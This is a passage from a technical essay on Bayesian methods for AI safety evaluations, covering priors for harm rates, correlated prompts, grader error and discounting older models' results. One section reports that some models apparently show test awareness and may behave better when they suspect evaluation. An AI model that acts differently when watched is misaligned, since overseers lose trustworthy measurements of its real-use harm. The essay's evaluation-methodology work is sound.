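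This rule treats a harm rate just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times higher, which is a weakness for safety work. Evaluators can add a second condition, such as requiring 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% and 99.9% confidence that it is below 5%. People may also disagree about the cost ratio. The developer pays for most of a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own costs will choose a lower $c$ than the public would.

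Any $c$ above 50% also leaves a range of probabilities in which neither a claim nor its opposite passes. If the probability that a capability is absent is 80% and $c$ is 95%, the evaluators can conclude neither that it is absent nor that it is present, so they need a default. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. The company writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, and its default is to treat its recent models as if they do and add the corresponding protections. A high cost ratio supports the same default.

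### What counts as one trial

A harm rate is a share of trials, so its meaning depends on what counts as a trial. A trial may be a prompt, a single reply or a campaign, in which a tester makes several attempts and learns from each one. Kaur adds that the rate depends on the model and also on how the testers elicit harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample.

A claim about a model's harm rate has to name the setting it applies to. According to Anthropic's card, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of harmful single-turn requests with no system prompt, and to 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt. The claim that "the model's harm rate is below 0.5%", which Anthropic does not make, would therefore be false in the first setting and uncertain in the second. Anthropic gives the 0.47% figure with a margin of 0.08 percentage points. If that is a 95% margin, the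 probability that the rate in the second setting is below 0.5% is about 77% under a reference prior.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur analyses, shows why the choice between counting prompts and counting replies matters. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply that the scoring judged more harmful than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled and scored five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful replies, the rate per reply was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The reported figures therefore do not establish whether fewer than 0.5% of replies were harmful.

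Kaur considers the rate per reply closer to what matters in deployment, because users receive replies. The rate per prompt may matter more for a determined attacker. If a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in five, someone who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Evaluators risk counting far too many trials when testing is done in campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial means starting from scratch, with a different tester or random seed. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's external testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. If these were 6,500 independent trials, then with a uniform prior, 95% of the posterior would lie below a success rate of 0.05%. If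 they amounted to ten campaigns, the limit would be 24%.

### Related prompts

Even when the prompt is the right unit, prompts are rarely independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one idea, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction comes from survey sampling. Suppose prompts come in families of $m$, and the outcomes of any two prompts in a family have correlation $\rho$. If one outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for a family has variance

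$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,].$$

Independent prompts would give a variance of $m\sigma^2$, so the correlation inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, and 520 prompts count as about 153. If the correlation were 1, each family would count as a single prompt, and 520 prompts would count as 21.

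A correction of this size can change the conclusion. The woman in the earlier example reached 98% after 10 harms in 200 prompts. If the design effect is 3.4, those data carry about as much information as 3 harms in 59 prompts, and her probability falls to about 68%. Kaur cautions that using the effective number of prompts in the ordinary formula is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model deals with the problem directly by giving each family its own harm rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the average.

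The same formula shows how much evaluators gain from sampling more replies to the same prompts. With 328 prompts, five replies each and a correlation of 0.5 between replies to one prompt, the 1,640 replies count as only 547 independent ones. Sampling more replies cannot raise this effective number above 328/0.5, or 656. Evaluators need new prompts to go further, at least if the claim extends beyond the prompts in the test. In its guidance document AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and more replies to the same prompts can settle only its accuracy on the fixed set.

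Repeating a prompt still helps to find the prompts on which a model is unreliable. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own Beta posterior, which can be used to calculate the worst prompt's refusal rate or the number of prompts with a refusal rate above some level. The method also chooses which prompt to repeat next, and in two tests of AI agents it needed 43–44% fewer runs than sampling every prompt equally. It gained little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way.

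Giving each prompt a separate prior can mislead when the claim concerns the average harm rate. Suppose evaluators sample five replies to each of 328 prompts, and none of the 1,640 replies is harmful. With a uniform prior for every prompt, each posterior is Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 14%. Averaging 328 independent posteriors gives a 95% interval from about 13% to 16%. The estimate is this high because 328 independent uniform priors, each nearly uninformative about its own prompt, together imply near-certainty before any testing that the average is close to 50%.

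A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the groups as related and learning from the data how much they differ. HiBayES is a collection of such models. In simplified form, if group $j$ has $k_j$ harmful replies in $n_j$ trials, then

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

The model pulls the groups' estimates towards a common average when $\sigma$ is small and leaves each group roughly at its own observed rate when $\sigma$ is large. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions mostly reflects reasoning, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the rates for the two subjects. Similarly, many easy prompts in a safety evaluation could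 hide a high harm rate on a smaller number of difficult ones.

HiBayES also includes beta-binomial models. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes a test in which models attempted tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, ten times each. Some tasks were solved on every attempt and others on none. A beta-binomial model fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial one, so ten attempts at one task gave much less evidence than ten attempts at different tasks.

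Partial pooling adds a prior on $\sigma$. In the coding and reasoning example, this prior favours values of about 0.1 or less, which matters little with thousands of questions per subject but could matter a great deal in a small safety evaluation. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and a category has 20 prompts and a harm rate near 5%, the category's own data get only about 1% of the weight in its estimate, and the average of the other categories gets the rest. A sceptic should object to this, since the purpose of the evaluation is often to find one bad category.

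Evaluators may not know which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), by Llewellyn and Gray, groups prompts with similar meanings and then fits a hierarchical model to the groups. On tests of resistance to attack, where prompts often cluster around known weaknesses, the method reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the test.

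### What developers report

To combine a result with a prior, readers need the number of harmful outcomes, the number of trials counted in the same unit, and some indication of how strongly the trials are related. Kaur looked for these in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one harm rate in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information about dependence between trials for readers to interpret such counts. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

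Anthropic's September 2026 card is better in places. It reports, for instance, that the model produced 245 full exploits in 250 trials of one cyber test. The table of harmless replies gives percentages and margins but no counts. If a margin $E$ comes from the standard formula for a rate $p$, readers can estimate the effective number of observations by working backwards:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

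For Fable 5.1 with no system prompt, a rate of 94.67% and a margin of 0.73 points give an effective sample size of about 3,600. For Opus 5, the margin is only 0.16 points, which gives about 53,000. If the margins are single standard errors, both sample sizes are about a quarter as large, but the result for Opus 5, the older model, still carries about 15 times as much information. The table does not explain the difference. For refusals of harmless requests, the card reports a rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 without a margin. The standard formula fails at 0%, so a posterior interval would be most useful here.

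The same card describes a test of influence operations with 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios, or 160 in total. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.1, these would be as informative as 84 independent conversations, and if it were 0.5, as informative as 29. Readers would not have to guess if developers published the correlation, which they can calculate from data they already have. Kaur's reporting template includes it, along with the unit and both counts.

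### Errors that no prior on the harm rate can repair

Bayesian updating and the design effect both deal with sampling error, which shrinks as evaluations grow. Other errors shift the whole result in one direction and don't shrink, so a larger evaluation makes the sceptic and the enthusiast agree with increasing confidence on a wrong number.

Grading is a common source of such errors, since a language model often does it. If the grader flags a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the evaluators observe a rate of

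$$s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

If a grader misses 40% of harmful replies and flags no harmless ones, a true rate of 0.8% is measured as 0.48%, so with enough prompts both readers would wrongly accept the claim "below 0.5%". If a grader catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 2% of harmless ones, a true rate of 0.5% is measured as 2.4%, and most of the replies it flags are harmless.

Anthropic writes that it deliberately keeps its grading of harmful requests conservative, and that it flagged many replies that discouraged drug use because they contained procedural detail. Such over-flagging makes it harder to establish that a model is safe, which a cautious reader may welcome, but it also makes it too easy to establish that a model has a dangerous capability.

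A grader can agree closely with human raters and still produce false findings. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a grader has little random error, so even a small consistent bias shows up as a statistically significant difference. The risk was smaller for yes-or-no scores but did not disappear.

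Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses prediction-powered inference to correct for grader error. Humans score a small random sample of the replies, and the analyst measures the average difference between their scores and the grader's. The method then adjusts the grader's average over all replies by that difference. The package requires at least 15 human labels, which is far too few for rare harms. If 1% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing no harmful ones.

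It makes more sense to check every flagged reply and a large sample of the others. Suppose a grader flags 20 of 2,000 replies, and humans confirm all 20, then check 300 of the remaining 1,980 and find no harm. With a uniform prior, the rate of missed harms could still be as high as 1%. That would mean about 20 more harmful replies, making the true harm rate twice the reported one.

A Bayesian analysis can give the grader's error rates their own priors, so that uncertainty about the grader widens the posterior for the harm rate. *Skewed Score* (2025) does something similar using a regression with separate terms for the system under test and the grader. In its simulated example, the regression can show which of two systems is better even though the automated grader and the human score differently. Another term can measure whether the grader favours particular systems. *LLM judges on trial*,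 the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, mentions studies in which automated graders gave higher marks to models from their own family and to longer answers. In one cyber test in Anthropic's card, the model under evaluation judges whether its own exploits used the intended vulnerability, although it must first capture a secret code to succeed.

Better grading cannot fix the error caused by test prompts that differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user messages. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the messages. The tests therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still represent real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. In principle the error could be unlimited,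 because a model might be harmless on every kind of request in the test and harmful on a kind that the test omits.

Weak elicitation also makes a model look safer than it is. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign draws out the harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the probability if it is acceptable. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

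One failure divides those odds by nine if $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, but by only 1.2 if $q_1 = 0.2$ and $q_0 = 0.05$. To estimate $q_1$, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and count how often they succeed. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and readers cannot weigh a failed campaign without it.

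Anthropic tests for weapons-related capabilities on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed, because the ordinary model's refusals would lower its scores. This addresses one cause of weak elicitation, though even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. The method brings out more of the model's ability, but it does not measure how often testers would find a capability the model has.

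A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this suspicion may be more common than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in one behavioural audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic flagged 43% of the transcripts as showing test awareness that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises the system card for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

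If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its observed harm rate can be far below its rate in real use. Suppose a model never does harm when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test in 43% of test conversations, the harm rate in real use is 1.75 times the observed rate. If it suspects a test in 95% of them, the rate in real use is 20 times the observed rate. A positive control does not solve this problem, since the control model may be less suspicious than the model under test.

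Readers can account for doubts about the test's realism by adding an unknown ratio of the harm rate in real use to the harm rate in the test. An enthusiast might set this ratio to 1. A sceptic who thinks it is about 3 would need the test to show a rate below 0.17% before accepting that the rate in use is below 0.5%. Running more test prompts will not resolve their disagreement about the ratio, because the prompts contain no information about it. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as monitoring the model in real use.

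## Setting the sceptical and the enthusiastic prior

Once evaluators have settled the claim, its threshold and the unit of counting, they can write down what each reader believes about the harm rate. The 1994 formula derived both priors from a trial's target effect, which most AI evaluations lack. Evaluators can instead set each prior from three numbers: the threshold in the claim, the probability the reader gives the claim beforehand, and the number of observations the reader's belief is worth.

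### Solving for the prior

A Beta prior with mean $m$ and an effective sample size of $N$ is Beta($Nm$, $N(1-m)$). If the threshold is $a$ and the reader gives the claim a probability of $q$, the evaluator needs the value of $m$ for which

$$P(\theta < a) = \int_0^a \frac{\theta^{Nm-1}(1-\theta)^{N(1-m)-1}}{B(Nm,\,N(1-m))}\,d\theta = q,$$

where $B$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. With $N$ held fixed, a higher mean always lowers the probability of the claim, so there is exactly one solution. Anyone with a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. For the claim "the harm rate is below 0.5%" and a belief worth 100 prompts, the search looks like this:

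| Prior mean | Prior probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 3% | 1.4% |

A reader whose mean is exactly at the threshold gives the claim a 68% probability, because these distributions have a long tail of high rates that pulls the mean up. The mean is a poor guide to how much a reader doubts the claim, so evaluators should always report the prior probability of the claim alongside the mean.

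A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so the mean, the effective sample size and the probability of the claim cannot all be chosen independently. With the mean fixed at 2%, the probability of the claim is 22% if the effective sample size is 50 prompts and 1.8% if it is 200.

The effective sample size deserves the most care. Yang and Kwiatkowski (2026), in *Bivariate Prior Specification for Bayesian Decision-Making in Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, use a similar procedure for drug trials with two outcomes. They fix the centre and weight of each prior, then solve for the spread that gives the same 5% tails as in the 1994 formula. In simulated trials of an effective drug with 10 patients per arm, approval rates under the two priors differed by about seven percentage points when each prior was worth one patient per arm. When each was worth 10 patients per arm, the sceptical prior led to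 approval in 7% of trials and the enthusiastic prior in 63%. When the trials had 50 patients per arm, these same priors both led to approval more than 99% of the time.

### Three priors for a harm rate below 0.5%

The running example uses the first and fourth rows of the table above, together with the uniform prior as a reference.

| Prior | Distribution | Mean | Worth in prompts | Prior probability of the claim |
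|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 100 | 8.8% |
| Enthusiastic | Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% | 100 | 94.1% |
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 0.5% |

The sceptic's figure needs no special software. When both parameters are whole numbers, the probability that a Beta(*a*, *b*) quantity lies below $x$ equals the probability of at least *a* successes in *a* + *b* − 1 trials that each succeed with probability $x$. Here, that means at least two harmful replies in 99 prompts at a rate of 0.5%:

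$$1 - 0.995^{99} - 99 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{98} = 1 - 0.609 - 0.303 = 0.088.$$

The enthusiast's 94.1% comes from numerical integration. Half of the prior's probability lies below a harm rate of about six in a million, and its mean reaches 0.1% only because of a small chance of much higher rates. A prior worth only 100 prompts needs this spike near zero to give the claim 94% probability. A Beta prior without the spike, such as Beta(1, 565), reaches the same probability but is worth more than five times as many prompts. A single harmful reply would change the spiked prior greatly, because it would raise the first parameter from 0.1 to 1.1.

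The uniform prior is not neutral about a claim that the harm rate is close to zero. It gives the claim a probability of 0.5%, because the claim covers 0.5% of the range of possible harm rates. The odds against the claim are therefore 199 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 under the sceptical prior. The uniform prior also puts half of its probability on harm rates above 50%, which hardly anyone expects of a model that has had safety training. However, evidence shifts it easily, since a few harmless replies make very high rates unlikely.

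The standard reference priors also disagree with one another. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, notes that the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, puts relatively more weight near zero. For a harm rate, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives the claim a probability of 4.5%, nine times the probability under the uniform prior.

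Choosing a Beta distribution is an assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, avoids it. The reader specifies only a few probabilities, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares the two approaches for software that has failed a few times in testing. The conservative priors required roughly ten times as many test runs as the Beta prior. Under some of them, no number of further failure-free runs could make up for a single failure. Two readers who both assign a claim 94% probability may therefore need very different amounts of evidence after a failure.

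Before they see any results, evaluators should publish the threshold, the required probability, both priors, the reasons for them and the prior probability of the claim. They can also simulate the evaluation in advance. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) distinguishes the fitting prior, used to analyse the data, from the sampling prior, used to generate imaginary data for planning. Suppose the fitting prior is the sceptic's, the required probability is 95% and the budget allows 1,000 independent prompts. The sceptic will then accept the claim only if there are no harmful replies. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful replies only 37% of the time, so the evaluators would know before starting that 1,000 prompts are probably too few.

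### Sources of belief

In the blog post *Specifying a prior distribution for a clinical trial*, Gelman objects to deriving priors from a trial's power calculation. A power calculation needs only a reasonable assumption about the effect, and the final analysis does not rely on that assumption, whereas a prior affects the result directly. He would rather build the prior from a statistical model of similar experiments.

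It is hard to decide which experiments are similar enough to use. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how AI systems would perform on new benchmarks, using prior means fitted to about 17.7 million responses from other public evaluations. Across 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the fitted means did slightly worse on average than a prior mean of 50%. For 46 of the pairs, the method had too few results from the same model and used an average over all models instead. A prior for a harm rate needs data from more similar experiments, such as tests of an earlier version of the model or of the same kind of harm.

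Experts can fill gaps in the data. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes software that turns expert opinion into priors. In the simplest method, an expert states a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the software matches a Beta distribution to them. Its effective sample size is

$$N = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1.$$

If an expert expects a response rate of 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, that belief carries as much weight as data from about 22 patients. If an expert expects a harm rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that belief carries as much weight as about 100 prompts, the same as the sceptic's prior. Experts who find standard deviations unnatural can instead give percentiles, such as the rates they think the true value has a 25% and an 80% chance of falling below.

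When several experts disagree, averaging their priors can hide the disagreement. The software measures the overlap between two priors on a scale from 0 to 1, and Penn advises reporting experts separately when the overlap is low. In the running example, the sceptic's and the enthusiast's priors have an overlap of about 0.31. An equal mixture of the two would give the claim a probability of 51%, which neither of them believes.

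### Discounting results from older models

Suppose the previous version of a model gave one harmful reply to 1,000 prompts. Using that result at full strength would treat the two versions as the same model, and ignoring it would waste relevant evidence. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, is a compromise. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $w$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by an initial prior $\pi_0$:

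$$p(\theta) \propto p(\text{old data} \mid \theta)^{w}\;\pi_0(\theta).$$

As *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) puts it, the two ends of the scale correspond to completely ignoring and completely trusting the old data. For a harm rate, each old observation counts as a fraction $w$ of a new one. If the older model gave $k_0$ harmful replies to $n_0$ prompts and the initial prior is Beta($a_0$, $b_0$), the power prior is

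$$\text{Beta}\big(a_0 + wk_0,\; b_0 + w(n_0-k_0)\big).$$

The old data contribute an effective sample size of $wn_0$. *hdbayes* (2025), the paper on a software package for such analyses, gives the same formula. With $w = 0.1$ and an initial prior of negligible weight, one harm in 1,000 prompts gives the enthusiast's prior, Beta(0.1, 99.9). Twenty harms in 1,000 prompts, perhaps from a rival model or a harder test, give the sceptic's prior, Beta(2, 98). The enthusiast and the sceptic could therefore have discounted real results by the same amount and disagree only about which results are relevant.

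The initial prior can matter more than the old data. If the enthusiast starts from a uniform prior instead of one with negligible weight, the result is Beta(1.1, 100.9), and the prior probability of the claim drops from 94% to 35%. The uniform prior adds one imaginary harmful reply, which counts ten times as much as the real one does after discounting.

Each old data set can have its own discount (*From priors to performance*, 2026), so data from a recent version could count for more than data from a related benchmark. Choosing the discount is harder. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), Ibrahim and Chen intended the discount to express how much the old and new data differ, and analysts usually try several fixed values.

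A rough calculation makes this idea concrete. Suppose harm rates change between versions by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a single reply has variance $\sigma^2 = \theta(1-\theta)$. The old rate then estimates the new one with variance $\sigma^2/n_0 + \tau^2$. New data with the same variance would need $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2/n_0+\tau^2)$ prompts, so

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n_0\tau^2/\sigma^2}.$$

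With a harm rate of 0.1%, a typical change of 0.3 percentage points and 1,000 old prompts, $w$ is 0.1. With 100,000 old prompts, the old data would still be worth only about 111 new prompts. Uncertainty about what changed between models limits how much a developer can learn about the next model from tests of the last one, however thorough those tests were.

Another version of the method estimates the discount from the data by giving $w$ its own prior. This version always discounts the old results, as the title of the 2022 paper states, even when the new results agree with them. When harms are rare, the data also provide little information for estimating the discount. For example, one harm in 1,000 prompts followed by none in 500 is little evidence of whether the two rates match. A fixed discount, published in advance, is easier to check.

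Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated the effect of borrowing too much from old data. They created eight artificial models, each with success rates on 30 questions, then randomly altered the models to imitate updates. The updates changed the models' ranking about 86% of the time. A small amount of old data helped recover the new ranking when there were few new trials. The largest amounts, up to 16 old trials per question, also helped at first, but as new trials accumulated, they made the ranking less accurate than it was under a uniform prior.

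Real updates may make an old model's results a poorer guide to its successor than these random changes do. New training can weaken a refusal habit, and a developer may change the safeguards around the model. A model may also have learned to refuse the published test prompts in particular. An old model's low harm rate may also reflect a lack of ability. If it could not write a working exploit, its record is weak evidence about a successor that can.

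The same question arises in medicine when researchers use results from adults to study a drug in children. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two diabetes drugs for which reviewers accepted this approach because the underlying biology of type 2 diabetes is similar in children and adults, although the disease progresses differently. AI evaluators rarely have a comparable explanation of why two models should fail at the same rate, which is a reason to heavily discount one model's results when assessing another.

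### Priors in current AI evaluations

AI evaluators who use Bayesian methods mostly choose reference priors. Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior by default and prove that it ranks models in the same order as average scores do. Kher and colleagues use a uniform prior to compare two chatbots' answers. For refusals of harmful requests, they use the Jeffreys prior because they weakly expect a model to nearly always refuse or nearly always answer a given prompt.

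Kaur goes further, using a reporting template to ask evaluators for the prior odds that a model is unsafe. These odds strongly affect how much testing a model needs. Kaur calculates that, with even odds and a cost ratio of 100, an evaluator needs 915 prompts without a harmful reply when the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the running example's odds, the same formula gives about 1,380 prompts for the sceptic and 360 for the enthusiast.

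There appears to be no published AI safety evaluation that reports its result under both a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior.

Choosing a prior carefully might not be worth the effort, because its influence seems to fade quickly. Ergun and colleagues replayed the same evidence under priors with means from 10% to 90%, each given the weight of two observations. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. After 31 observed outcomes, the scores for all these priors were between 0.174 and 0.175.

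That is reassuring for a benchmark on which models succeed about half the time, but not for a harm rate near zero. If two priors are each worth $N$ observations and have means $m$ and $m'$, their predictions after $n$ outcomes differ by

$$\frac{N}{N+n}\,|m-m'|.$$

If the two priors have means of 10% and 90% and a weight of two each, their predictions still differ by 4.8 percentage points after 31 outcomes, almost ten times the 0.5% threshold. Errors of this size barely change the Brier score. After 31 prompts with no harmful replies, a uniform prior predicts a harm rate of 3%. If the true rate is 0.5%, that prediction is six times the true rate, but the error adds only 0.0006 to the score.

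The result also depends on the priors being weak. When Ergun and colleagues gave their fitted prior a weight of 32 observations instead of two, the score after 31 outcomes worsened from 0.174 to 0.192. Each prior in the running example has the weight of 100 prompts, so after 31 prompts it would still have 76% of the weight in its reader's estimate. The two readers' estimates would differ by about 1.5 percentage points, three times the threshold, and would need 1,800 prompts to come within 0.1 points of each other.

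### Are the bounds arbitrary?

A commenter on Gelman's post disliked sceptical and enthusiastic priors because "they're arbitrary", and wanted informative priors to be based on actual data. The running example is open to this objection because nothing requires the sceptic to expect a harm rate of 2%. A sceptic who expected 1% would give the claim a probability of 39% instead of 9%.

Spiegelhalter, Myles and colleagues (2000) accept in *Bayesian methods in health technology assessment* that priors involve judgement and that people's stated beliefs have predictable biases. They defend standard priors, such as the sceptical one, as a way to mark out a reasonable range of opinion. On this view, a Bayesian analysis shows how evidence should change an opinion and need not give the single correct answer. The sceptic's 2% can therefore be wrong as an estimate and still be useful as a bound, because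 evidence that convinces the sceptic should also convince everyone who started out less doubtful.

This last step holds only among readers whose beliefs carry the same weight. Suppose a reader expects a harm rate of 1%, compared with the sceptic's 2%, but holds that belief with the weight of 1,000 prompts. After 1,500 prompts without a harmful reply, the sceptic gives the claim a probability of 99.7%, while this reader gives it only about 80%. A range of opinion therefore needs a limit on confidence as well as on the expected rate.

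The defence also assumes that people can agree on what is reasonable. In medicine, many earlier trials show how often new treatments work and how large their effects tend to be. AI safety has no comparable record, since developers seldom publish harm rates with the counts needed to interpret them. If one expert considers 2% pessimistic and another considers it naive, the claim that the evidence convinces the sceptic applies only to one hypothetical reader, and critics can still call the choice of prior arbitrary.

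In that case, evaluators can still work backwards from the result and report which readers it would convince, so that each reader can see whether they are among them without accepting anyone else's bounds. If the required probability is 95%, 1,500 harmless replies in a row would convince a reader whose belief is worth 100 prompts and who expected a harm rate of 4%, but not one who expected 5%. The same result would convince a reader who expected 2% if their belief is worth 200 prompts, but not if it is worth 300.

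The remaining dispute is whether a reasonable person could hold a prior beyond the line, and evidence can help answer that. Spiegelhalter and colleagues insist that nobody should take a prior seriously unless its evidential basis is explicit. If comparable models have recently shown harm rates of 5% on the same kind of test, a reader who expects 5% is reasonable, and the developer needs more than 1,500 prompts. If none has exceeded 1%, that reader should have to explain why this model would be worse. The enthusiast should have to justify their prior too, and such justification matters most when the developer chooses both priors.

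## Worked example with few or no harmful outputs

Suppose the evaluators in the running example send the model 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, and get no harmful replies. They have set 95% as the probability required to claim that the harm rate is below 0.5%. This result leaves the first parameter of each Beta prior unchanged and adds 520 to the second.

The sceptic's posterior is therefore Beta(2, 618). By the same whole-number rule as before, the probability of the claim equals the probability of at least two harmful replies in 619 prompts at a rate of 0.5%:

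$$1 - 0.995^{619} - 619 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{618} = 1 - 0.045 - 0.140 = 0.815.$$

Under the uniform prior the posterior is Beta(1, 521), and the probability is $1 - 0.995^{521} = 0.927$. The enthusiast's figure again needs numerical integration.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Probability of the claim before | After 0 harms in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Beta(2, 618) | 0.32% | 8.8% | 81.5% |
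| Uniform | Beta(1, 521) | 0.19% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Enthusiastic | Beta(0.1, 619.9) | 0.016% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

The clean result multiplies the odds of the claim by about 45 for both the sceptic and the enthusiast. They agree on the strength of the evidence and still differ because they began so far apart. An honest report of the result could read:

The model gave no harmful replies to 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the probability that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.5% is 81.5% for a sceptic whose prior probability was 9%, 93% under a uniform prior, and 99.9% for an enthusiast whose prior probability was 94%. The sceptic's figure is below the required 95%, so this evaluation does not establish that the harm rate is below 0.5%.

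The report should also describe how the evaluators looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. In an AI evaluation, that depends partly on the share of harmful replies that the grader misses.

Reporting only a reference prior would still require choosing one. With the same 520 prompts, the claim has a probability of 97.8% under the Jeffreys prior, so it passes at 95%, but it fails under the uniform prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show that results typically depend on this choice when the count is zero. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Across symmetric priors that statisticians might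 call uninformative, the 95% upper limit for the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what doctors already know. The old agent harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, and a prior with that mean, given only as much weight as data from 28 patients, puts the upper limit at 0.11%.

### How many prompts would persuade each reader

Under the uniform prior, *n* clean prompts are enough when $0.995^{\,n+1} \le 0.05$, which first happens at *n* = 597. The other two priors need a numerical search. The table also gives the total number of prompts each reader would need if one reply were harmful.

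| Prior | Prompts needed with no harms | Prompts needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 848 | 1,159 |
| Uniform | 597 | 946 |
| Enthusiastic | 17 | 537 |

With one harmful reply in 520 prompts, the sceptic gives the claim a probability of 60%. That is lower than after a clean result but far higher than the original 8.8%, because one in 520 is a rate of only 0.19%. The enthusiast's probability falls to 94.6%, just short of the requirement. The enthusiast would have accepted the claim after 17 clean prompts, but a single harmful reply raises the number needed by 520, because it makes the near-zero rates favoured by the enthusiastic prior very unlikely.

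### Allowing for related prompts

All these figures assume independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4 and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The sceptic's posterior becomes Beta(2, 251), and the probability of the claim drops from 81.5% to 36%, compared with 54% under the uniform prior and 98% under the enthusiastic one. The sceptic would now need about 2,900 clean prompts of this kind instead of 848.

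Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model over this shortcut, and for a clean result the choice matters. The design effect describes how much the number of harms varies, whereas the evidence from a clean result depends on the probability of getting no harms at all. With a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model draws each family's harm rate from Beta($9\theta$, $9(1-\theta)$), where $\theta$ is the average rate. For small $\theta$, the probability that a family of 25 produces no harm is about

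$$\exp\!\left[-9\theta\left(\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{33}\right)\right] = e^{-12.3\,\theta}.$$

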